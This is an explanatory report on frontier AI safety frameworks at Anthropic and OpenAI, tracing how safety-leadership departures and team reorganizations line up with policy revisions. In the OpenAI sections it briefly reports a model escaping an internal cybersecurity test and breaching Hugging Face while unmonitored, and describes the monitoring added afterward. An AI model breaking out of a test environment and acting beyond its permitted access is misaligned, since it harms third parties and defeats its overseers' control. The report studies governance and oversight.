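# Departures and reorganizations of safety leadership before changes to AI safety policies

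## What safety frameworks promise and who is responsible for them

A safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds advanced AI sets out how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and how those capabilities will affect its safeguards and its decisions about training and release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar policies by early 2026, and regulators in California, New York and the European Union had built on these texts.

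The companies wrote the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. Fairly few people draft the text, run the tests and sign the decisions, and since 2023 some of them have resigned, changed jobs or seen their teams broken up. Do a framework's commitments weaken when the people who wrote or enforced it leave or move, and if so, why? A commitment weakens if, after a revision, it requires less, covers less, is less binding or has fewer people checking it. A revision that follows a departure is weak evidence that the departure caused it, because companies revise policies and people leave jobs for many reasons.

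### From a dangerous capability to a decision on release

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field. OpenAI measures the help against what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021.

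Staff test for this before release. They start with automated evaluations covering five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and decide in advance what score would suggest that the model has crossed the threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses requests, since a real attacker might find a way around refusals. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside specialists. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

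If the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask for, or limit access to verified users. It must also protect the model against theft while development continues. Staff describe how well these safeguards work in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads both reports and recommends release, further testing or stricter conditions. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The rule on High models was introduced in version 2 of the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

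At "Critical", the level above High, OpenAI's duty starts before release, because it must halt further development of a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the update was still in preparation in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. The rating therefore does restrict who gets a model, but OpenAI had to work out how tight the restriction should be as it went.

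The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers the same biological danger with promises of different strength. Anthropic promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security around the model itself. Anthropic also publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

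Version 3 drops the pause commitment, Anthropic's earlier promise not to train or deploy a model until adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors can show strong safety measures of their own. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

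These frameworks leave much to judgment. Somebody has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice or a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Anthropic says in the changelog to version 3.4 that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) had already said on its policy updates page in February that ruling out an earlier form of that threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Handling incidents also requires judgment. Under a disclosure scheme that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, researchers report unintended model behavior to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A framework can therefore become laxer in practice when different people apply it, even if its text stays the same.

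### Who proposes, who approves and who can override

A safety framework depends on several roles, and one person sometimes holds more than one of them. A drafter writes the text and knows the reason for each provision. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Evaluators design and run the tests. One officer is accountable for compliance. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes updates, approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, ensures that the policy has enough resources, receives reports of breaches and settles questions of interpretation. An advisory group, such as OpenAI's SAG, weighs the evidence but does not make the final decision. The chief executive makes that decision, alone or jointly. A board sits above the chief executive, as does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit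 Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board.

| | Anthropic (RSP 3.4) | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff, whose reports the SAG reviews |
| Decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Can override the decision | No explicit power; the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if comparison with competitors plays a major role | The board, which may reverse a decision |
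| Proposes an amendment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No named proposer |
| Approves an amendment | The board, in consultation with the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, on the SAG's recommendation; the board may reverse |
| Publishes changes | By the date they take effect, with a changelog | No deadline in the framework |

At Anthropic, much depends on who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive both sign the judgment on risk and any proposal to change the rules, and the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The wording suggests that the two must act together on amendments. If so, an officer who objects to a change can hold it up by declining to propose it, and replacing the officer may remove that obstacle. The Trust has no vote on amendments, although since version 3.2, of April 2026,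 it can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Employees provide a further check, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and staff can report a breach anonymously. When a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board.

OpenAI's advisers have less power to obstruct. The company's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, expects the chair to rotate, and can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. An adviser can therefore leave through non-renewal, without a visible dismissal, though the framework allows reappointment for continuity. The formal check on leadership is the board, whose Safety and Security Committee can request information and review decisions.

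In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets Californian and European law and has a more exact amendment procedure than the Preparedness Framework. The SAG, the Head of Preparedness, the General Counsel and several other named executives may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must then publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but outsiders have a stronger claim to an explanation when it amends the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

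Practice may also drift from either text. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews every deployment within the policy's scope. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. A blog post does not amend a policy, and the phrase may just be loose drafting, but someone tracking the group's role would want to ask about it.

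### Kinds of leadership change

For the purpose of judging a framework, a leadership change occurs when someone who wrote or enforced it leaves, is dismissed or is reassigned, when their post stays vacant, or when their team is dissolved or merged. These changes might affect a policy in quite different ways.

Someone who resigns usually chooses when to leave and may have time to hand over work and explain past decisions. They may also speak publicly, which can make it harder for the company to weaken its safety policy later. Anthropic commits in its RSP not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. But someone may also resign for a better offer elsewhere and have no objection to raise.

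After a dismissal, the handover may be poor or absent, and remaining colleagues may conclude that objecting puts their jobs at risk. The effect on a framework could then go beyond the loss of one person's vote. Reassignment is gentler and harder to see from outside. The person still works at the company and can explain to a successor what a provision was for, but someone else now has the authority to sign off.

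The effect of a vacancy depends on the policy's wording. Anthropic's RSP requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer who takes part in every approval, so a vacancy would raise the question of who else may sign. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the Head of Preparedness no role by name and mentions only a "safety organization leader" who works with the SAG, so OpenAI can keep approving releases while that post is empty. The vacancy would instead hurt the quality of the tests and leave the next draft of the policy without a senior person whose job was to argue for it.

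Breaking up or merging a team can reduce a company's capacity to do the safety work it has promised. The promise to test may stay in the text while the people who knew how to run the tests scatter across product groups, or the same people may continue under another manager with nothing lost. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article for The Next Web, describes a current dispute in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains. It would help more to know who now runs the evaluations, whom they report to, and whether that manager is also responsible for release dates than to know whether "disbanded" is the right word.

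### Four ways to connect a departure with a revision

If a senior safety officer leaves in the autumn and the company publishes a softer policy in the spring, one explanation is that the officer had been defending a provision of the old policy, and that nobody with enough standing or knowledge objected when colleagues later proposed cutting it. In that case, the departure helped cause the change, and a capable successor with the same authority might have prevented it.

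The policy decision may instead have caused the departure. In this case, the company had already decided to drop the provision, and the officer fought the decision, lost, and then left. Drafting and approval take months, so the new policy is published after the departure, and anyone who compares only the public dates will take the departure for the cause. A successor would have made little difference, since the company decided to drop the provision while the officer was still in the post.

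A departure and a later policy change may also share a cause, such as competition. Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that a developer that pauses alone cedes the lead to less careful rivals, and the same pressure could persuade a safety officer that the job was no longer worth doing. An accident can also lead to both. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 18 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The breach and Astra's approach to the Critical threshold are reason enough for a rewrite, although the timing and the disputed story about the preparedness team could suggest that the framework was weakened after its defenders left. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards alongside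 the rewrite, isolating research systems more strictly and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

The last possibility is coincidence, which is more likely when a company revises its policy often. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February 24 and July 8, 2026, with at most 43 days between consecutive versions. Anyone who left the company in that period therefore left within about six weeks of a new version, regardless of why they left or what the version contained. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power.

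## OpenAI's changes of safety leadership, 2023–2026

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing when a person left a role, who took it over, and when the company began to rewrite the policy. The dates are hard to establish for OpenAI because the company has run several safety teams with similar names and moved people between them, and reporters have often confused one team's leader with another's.

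### Three safety teams in 2023

Safety Systems, which Lilian Weng led, worked on the models the public was already using, for example by training them to refuse harmful requests. Superalignment, which OpenAI announced on July 5, 2023, studied how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

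OpenAI created its Preparedness team in late October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that the team would drive the Preparedness Framework, complementing the existing work of Safety Systems. On December 18, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, labeled a beta, which also set up the Safety Advisory Group.

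The leadership of Preparedness, and later of Safety Systems, bears more directly on whether OpenAI kept the framework's commitments than the leadership of Superalignment does. Press accounts of OpenAI's safety exits usually begin with Superalignment, but that team did research and did not run the framework's tests.

### Departures under the first framework, May to November 2024

Sutskever, who had voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman in the board crisis of November 2023, announced on May 14, 2024 that he was leaving. Leike resigned within hours and three days later publicly criticized the company's priorities. On May 17 the press reported that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment. The company said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. People disagreed only about whether that work would survive the move. Jakub Pachocki became chief scientist, and John Schulman, another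 cofounder, took over the scientific lead on alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI did not revise the framework for another eleven months.

On July 23, 2024, the press reported that Madry no longer ran Preparedness. Altman then wrote on X that Madry had started on an important new research project, and that Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela would take over the team as part of an effort to unify safety work. The new job centered on AI reasoning, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Madry did not contest the move in public. He stayed at OpenAI until May 2026, so for almost two years his successors could still ask him to explain clauses in the first framework.

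The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could manage AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced on October 23, 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would close, with its members moving elsewhere in the company. He wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. He had no successor. Because the team was advisory, closing it removed an internal critic but did not change how OpenAI approved models.

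Weng announced on November 8 that she would leave on November 15. Since August she had been vice president of research and safety, a promotion from her role in Safety Systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of Safety Systems in 2024. His work included the preparedness evaluations, so part of the framework's testing already fell under Safety Systems. Weng's exit left Quiñonero Candela in sole charge of Preparedness.

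### The 2025 revision and the empty post

OpenAI published the second version of the framework on April 15, 2025. Accounts differ on who was leading Preparedness that day. Around the beginning of April, Quiñonero Candela had written on LinkedIn that he was joining OpenAI's health team as an intern to get back to building things himself. Later press accounts date his departure from Preparedness to July 2025, when he became head of recruiting. Both may be right if he stopped doing the work in the spring but kept the title until the summer.

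If the head of the responsible team changed jobs in April, OpenAI released its revision about two weeks later, but if he changed jobs in July, he still led the team at the release. Either way, he probably led it for most of the drafting, since OpenAI is unlikely to have written the new version in two weeks. His departure is therefore unlikely to have caused any of the changes in it.

OpenAI kept applying the rules while the head of Preparedness post was vacant, since the procedure in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns no step to that role. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, the first model to be treated that way, and activated the corresponding safeguards. Heidecke ran Safety Systems throughout the vacancy.

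OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness in late December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the person would lead the technical strategy and execution of the framework and would sit within Safety Systems. OpenAI had introduced Preparedness in 2023 as a team alongside Safety Systems, so at some point it had moved Preparedness under Safety Systems. Madry's successors therefore had the same title as he did but ranked lower in the company.

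The advertisement drew attention mostly for its pay of up to $555,000 a year. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reported that Altman announced the appointment on Tuesday, February 3, 2026. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* gives February 4, probably because it was already Wednesday in India. The post had been empty for between six and ten months, depending on when Quiñonero Candela's tenure ended.

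The new head was Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic data for the Gemini models. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and promised to work with him on changes across the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported the hire alongside OpenAI's disclosure that a new coding model had received a High rating in cybersecurity, so he arrived as the framework was starting to impose conditions in a second field. His published career includes no work on drafting a safety framework, so he must have learned anything he knew about the reasons behind this one on the job.

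In the same month OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had formed in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. When the press reported the closure on February 11, 2026, OpenAI described it as routine reorganization. Achiam became chief futurist and had left the company by August. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* counts the closure, along with those of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, as part of the dismantling of OpenAI's long-term risk work. It then calls Preparedness the third safety unit to disappear in two years, which is correct only if the count excludes Superalignment, which ended 26 months earlier. Mission Alignment had no part in testing models, so it can be given little weight in a record of changes that could affect the framework.

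### Safety under research, July 2026

On July 10, 2026, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving. Chief Research Officer Mark Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. According to Stan, Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems during the search for a permanent one. Stan calls Glaese's position newly created, but Weng held a very similar title for three months in 2024. Stan may have Weng's role in mind when writing that OpenAI had folded safety into research for the second time in less than two years.

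Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, instead reports that the joint executive replaces Heidecke's role. That would mean OpenAI abolished the post rather than filling it temporarily, as Stan reports it did. Stan's version is more detailed, including Jain's name and the search, and it fits later events, since OpenAI still had someone in the job in August.

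The date Heidecke stopped work is less certain. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported on July 9 that one of OpenAI's top "safety and policy executives" would leave on July 24. That executive may not be Heidecke, because Chang's report came a day before Wired's and "safety and policy" is an odd description of someone who ran model safety.

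Heidecke's job also carried the formal power to propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published six weeks earlier. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the head of Safety Systems among the leaders who may do so. The company must also assess the framework at least once a year. An interim head can presumably propose changes and take part in the assessment, but perhaps with less standing to press a proposal that the research leadership dislikes, since Jain's superior was now also responsible for research.

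### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

By August 17, 2026, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Other outlets repeated the story within hours. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, passed on the company's supposed reason, and Adnkronos added that Scandinaro was staying to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. These accounts all derive from the Financial Times report, so they don't independently confirm it.

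OpenAI denied the story on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin at The Next Web, and described research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety." ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement word for word, so it was evidently prepared. Constantin added a note to her article admitting that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

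Both sides say that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, but they disagree on whether these people still make up a team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. OpenAI's three subjects are the three categories of risk that the second version of the framework tracks, so on paper each category had someone in charge, and the evaluations could have continued without interruption.

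OpenAI may no longer have a head of Preparedness above the three subject leaders, since its statement does not mention one. If Scandinaro moved to self-improvement, he was probably one of those three leaders. He would then have gone from running the whole program to running one of its three subjects, less than six months after Altman announced him as the person who would lead the company's response to severe risks.

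Constantin judged that no single team any longer held "the whole picture". That is a fair worry about risks that cross categories, such as a model using its hacking skill to escape a test, which is roughly what had happened at Hugging Face weeks earlier. It is weaker support for the claim that the tests themselves had suffered. All three leaders reported to Jain, so she did have the whole picture in that sense, but she also had to run the rest of Safety Systems.

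OpenAI called Jain "interim" head of Safety Systems in the July memo and "our head of safety" in the August statement. It may have confirmed her in the meantime, or a spokesperson may have shortened the title. The subject leaders reported to Jain, and she reported to Glaese, who was also responsible for research.

### A rewrite announced, and no new version by mid-November

On the day of its denial, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company believed that the document, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Hugging Face breach had exposed one gap, which was that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that this was because OpenAI had underestimated the model. The new monitoring checks every token (a small unit of text) that a model produces and should raise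 an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It had applied to Astra since August 7 whenever the model used tools.

So OpenAI had changed its practice eleven days before it announced the rewrite, and it continued in the same way through the autumn. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In a post on November 18, it described a process in which a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. It also mentioned safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Neither the post nor the passages on Astra mention a third version of the framework.

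Two other publications could be mistaken for one. On October 29 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* calls it a "framework" too. The Model Spec covers honesty and respect for users' intentions but does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The other is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was published almost three months before the rewrite. In early November the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page were about GPT-6 Cyber, the prevention of violence and a tool for stopping AI workloads.

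As far as OpenAI's posts show, version 2 was still in force on November 18, three months after the company had declared it out of date. Some of the delay could reflect care, and the safeguards introduced in the meantime were mostly stricter than before. But rules published only in blog posts are easier to drop than rules in a framework, because they have no amendment procedure. OpenAI had written in May that the Preparedness Framework was meant to reflect its "evolving practices", which suggests that the company expects the text to follow what staff do.

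### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the early autumn of 2026. It confirmed on October 1 that it had parted with three people, according to Vedomosti's *Руководитель направления по безопасности OpenAI ушел в отставку*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that security staff suspected the three of leaking details of model designs to an outside safety researcher and asked them to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, they found self-deleting Signal chats with the outside researcher. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

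OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and it denied that their safety concerns played any part. The researchers reject this explanation and say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. They had been arguing inside the company against model designs that would be harder for people to monitor. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that monitoring is important, and the company says it already works with outside safety organizations.

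No report says the three wrote or enforced the framework, and none names their successors. Their dismissal is not strictly a leadership change as defined earlier. It belongs in the record because it may have made colleagues more cautious, and because it came during the rewrite, when OpenAI most needed staff who would object to a bad draft.

David Robinson's departure is more closely connected to the Preparedness Framework. Business Insider reported on Friday, October 2, that he had left the previous week, and The Atlantic published his essay on why he thought OpenAI's culture was unsafe the next day. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft the framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI responded that it pauses training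 or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it did not dispute his role. No report names a successor.

Robinson left about five weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite, so his departure cannot explain the decision to revise the framework, though it might affect the new version's content. By the end of September 2026, Madry, Weng, Heidecke and Robinson had all left, taking with them much of what OpenAI knew about why the first two versions were written as they were.

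Madry returned to OpenAI, announcing on October 19 that what he had thought was a departure had turned out to be more of a sabbatical, as La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports. Pachocki had asked him to work on the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy. The role is advisory, alongside the chief scientist, and none of the announcements put him in charge of the Preparedness Framework. Still, people working on the framework's third version could again consult Madry, who led the team behind the first.

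### Who was head of what

Mint gets Robinson's job title wrong. It calls him OpenAI's "Safety Systems team leader" and says he was promoted to that post in 2024, but the same article lists Heidecke, as head of Safety Systems, among the executives who had already left. Heidecke held the post from 2024 until July 2026, and Jain succeeded him.

Most other reports describe a narrower job. Vedomosti's headline calls Robinson the head of OpenAI's safety work, but its text says he was in charge of transparency for safety systems. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says he led transparency work on the safety team. Infobae says he was in charge of writing the safety reports. He most likely led the transparency group within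 Safety Systems, and Mint, which drew on his LinkedIn profile for his career, probably mistook the department's name for his job title.

If the mistake went uncorrected, OpenAI would appear to have lost two heads of Safety Systems in under three months, along with an officer entitled to propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In fact, it lost someone who had helped write the Preparedness Framework, though his title did not indicate this. That is probably the more important loss for judging a framework.

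Other reports contain the same confusion. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness to Strengthen AI Safety* says that OpenAI created the post in late 2025 and that its holder leads Safety Systems, but also that Scandinaro replaces Madry, who had held the post two years before. Infobae and La Nación call Madry a former head of safety, although he ran only Preparedness, and for only nine months. OpenAI added to the confusion by calling Jain its "head of safety". It is safer to rely on a title after checking whether someone else already held it on the date in question.

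### Framework versions and leadership changes side by side

OpenAI completed only one revision of the Preparedness Framework in these three years. From May 2024 on, it never went much longer than ten months without changing its safety leaders or teams, so a revision on almost any date would have come soon after someone left. The table gives the date each change became public and, where it differs and is known, the date it took effect.

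| Made public | Change in people or teams | Who took over | Framework at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5, 2023 | Superalignment starts under Sutskever and Leike | New team | None |
| October 2023 | Preparedness starts under Madry | New team | Version 1 (beta) follows on December 18, 2023 |
| May 14–17, 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave; Superalignment ends | Pachocki as chief scientist; Schulman for alignment, until August | Version 1 |
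| July 23, 2024 | Madry moves from Preparedness to research | Quiñonero Candela and Weng | Version 1 |
| October 23, 2024 | Brundage leaves; AGI Readiness ends | Nobody; staff move to other teams | Version 1 |
| November 8, 2024 (effective November 15) | Weng leaves | Heidecke already at Safety Systems; Quiñonero Candela alone at Preparedness | Version 1 |
| April or July 2025 | Quiñonero Candela leaves Preparedness | Nobody until February 2026 | Version 2, published April 15, 2025 |
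| February 3, 2026 | Scandinaro becomes head of Preparedness | Fills the vacancy | Version 2 |
| February 11, 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | Nobody; Achiam becomes chief futurist | Version 2 |
| May 2026 | Madry leaves OpenAI | Not a framework post | Version 2; *Frontier Governance Framework* added May 28 |
| July 10, 2026 (effective date unclear) | Heidecke leaves; safety teams move under Glaese | Jain, at first as interim head | Version 2 |
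| By August 17, 2026 (reportedly effective end of July) | Preparedness disbanded, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Three subject leaders under Jain | Version 2; rewrite announced August 18 |
| October 1, 2026 (dismissed earlier) | Korbak, Balesni and Wang dismissed | No successors reported | Version 2, under which OpenAI had rated Astra Critical on September 1 |
| October 2, 2026 (left the week before) | Robinson leaves | No successor reported | Version 2 |
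| October 19, 2026 | Madry announces his return, to work with Pachocki | New role | Version 2; no version 3 apparent by November 18 |

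## Anthropic's changes of safety leadership, 2023–2026

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while OpenAI published two versions of its framework. The people in charge changed much less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic has named two Responsible Scaling Officers, both cofounders who still worked there in October 2026. The biggest change to the policy's text, the removal of the pause commitment, followed a year of work led by Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company only in 2025 but had helped invent this kind of policy in 2023.

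### From McCandlish to Kaplan

In the first version of the RSP, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, as Williams and Freund note. Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer, held the role for about a year and oversaw the policy's initial implementation. On October 15, 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, would succeed him. McCandlish stayed in the leadership to concentrate on his technical job, so Kaplan could ask him how he had interpreted the policy's clauses.

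Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy at the same time. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out standard ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. One set of tests had no proper safety margin between the model's current abilities and the threshold. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. That experience could explain both the new rules and the new officer. Anthropic gave no sign that McCandlish had opposed the revision.

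Kaplan took over a stronger post than McCandlish had held. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 expanded the officer's duties. It also dropped the plan for the board to approve specific evaluations in advance, because the best tests changed too often. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and some of the board's judgment passed to the chief executive and the officer, who decided whether to accept the argument.

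Both officers also had senior jobs building the models they were supposed to check. A cofounder can tell other executives that a launch must wait, which a lower-ranking compliance manager might find difficult. But he also has a lot to gain from the launch. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO Dario* reports that Kaplan held about 242 million Anthropic shares when the company filed to go public in October 2026, slightly more than Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

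### The search for a Head of Responsible Scaling

On the day of the handover, Anthropic also opened a position for a Head of Responsible Scaling, who would coordinate the many teams that had to comply with the policy and help revise it. The officer also ran the company's science and could hardly do this work alone.

The ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse required work from several departments. Engineers had to build filters into Anthropic's products and keep the filters fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decided who should get an exemption. Partners that sold access to Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These teams had different managers and priorities, and Karnofsky, who worked on the RSP from 2025, credits it with getting them to cooperate. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with staff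 across the departments to keep the work on track.

It is unclear who, if anyone, became Head of Responsible Scaling. Anthropic's policy updates page does not name one, and the governance section of version 3.4 gives the post no duties. Karnofsky joined three months after the job was advertised, to work mainly on the RSP. He describes himself as an adviser who reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer and answered teams' questions about what ASL-3 required. That covers much of the advertised work, but Anthropic may have hired him separately. Even if the post stayed empty, Anthropic could approve models and amend the policy, as OpenAI could without a head of Preparedness.

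### A year of drafting version 3.0

In 2023 Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to companies. METR's first post on the subject allowed that a developer might continue despite the danger if rivals were pressing ahead and it had exhausted its other options, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky never thought the purpose of these policies was to make one company stop alone.

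He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the RSP, joined full-time in January 2025, and by his own account started pushing for a rewrite that February. Version 3.0 followed about twelve months later. In the meantime, Anthropic amended the existing policy, releasing version 2.1 in March 2025 and version 2.2 in May. Version 2.2 narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

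Also in May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. Karnofsky worked on the report that explained to the board and the public why the company believed it met the standard. He saw colleagues hesitate to loosen a filter because they would have to explain the change in the next edition. Anthropic calls the report a "proto-Risk Report", and version 3.0 extends the practice with regular Risk Reports.

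The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, went worse. People at the company understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and the leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development or restricting it almost as severely. He also felt strong pressure to find that models had not crossed the thresholds, since finding that they had could greatly damage the company. He does not think anyone made an unreasonable judgment. His account deserves some weight because it reflects badly on his employer, but he is also arguing for his own draft.

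Anthropic had come close to one of its thresholds by the time it adopted version 3.0. On February 10, 2026, two weeks earlier, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, a judgment it admitted was too subjective. Karnofsky started arguing for the change when all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, so the approach to this threshold cannot have set off the rewrite, though it may have hurried the end of it. The drafting dates therefore partly answer the objection that Anthropic relaxed the rules just as they were about to constrain it. Karnofsky wanted the change made sooner because he thought that dropping a commitment at the last moment would send rivals a worse signal.

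Karnofsky weighed two milder options. First, Anthropic could have written the new policy but held it back until it needed the old one's escape clause. Karnofsky feared that staff would have to work from two incompatible plans, and that other companies would learn they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Second, Anthropic could have added the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap while keeping the pause. He thought the people writing the Risk Reports would then always be under pressure to show that no threshold had been crossed. Some colleagues doubted that the Roadmap's goals would motivate work as strongly as the threat of a pause had. Karnofsky was fairly optimistic that they would, but called it an open question.

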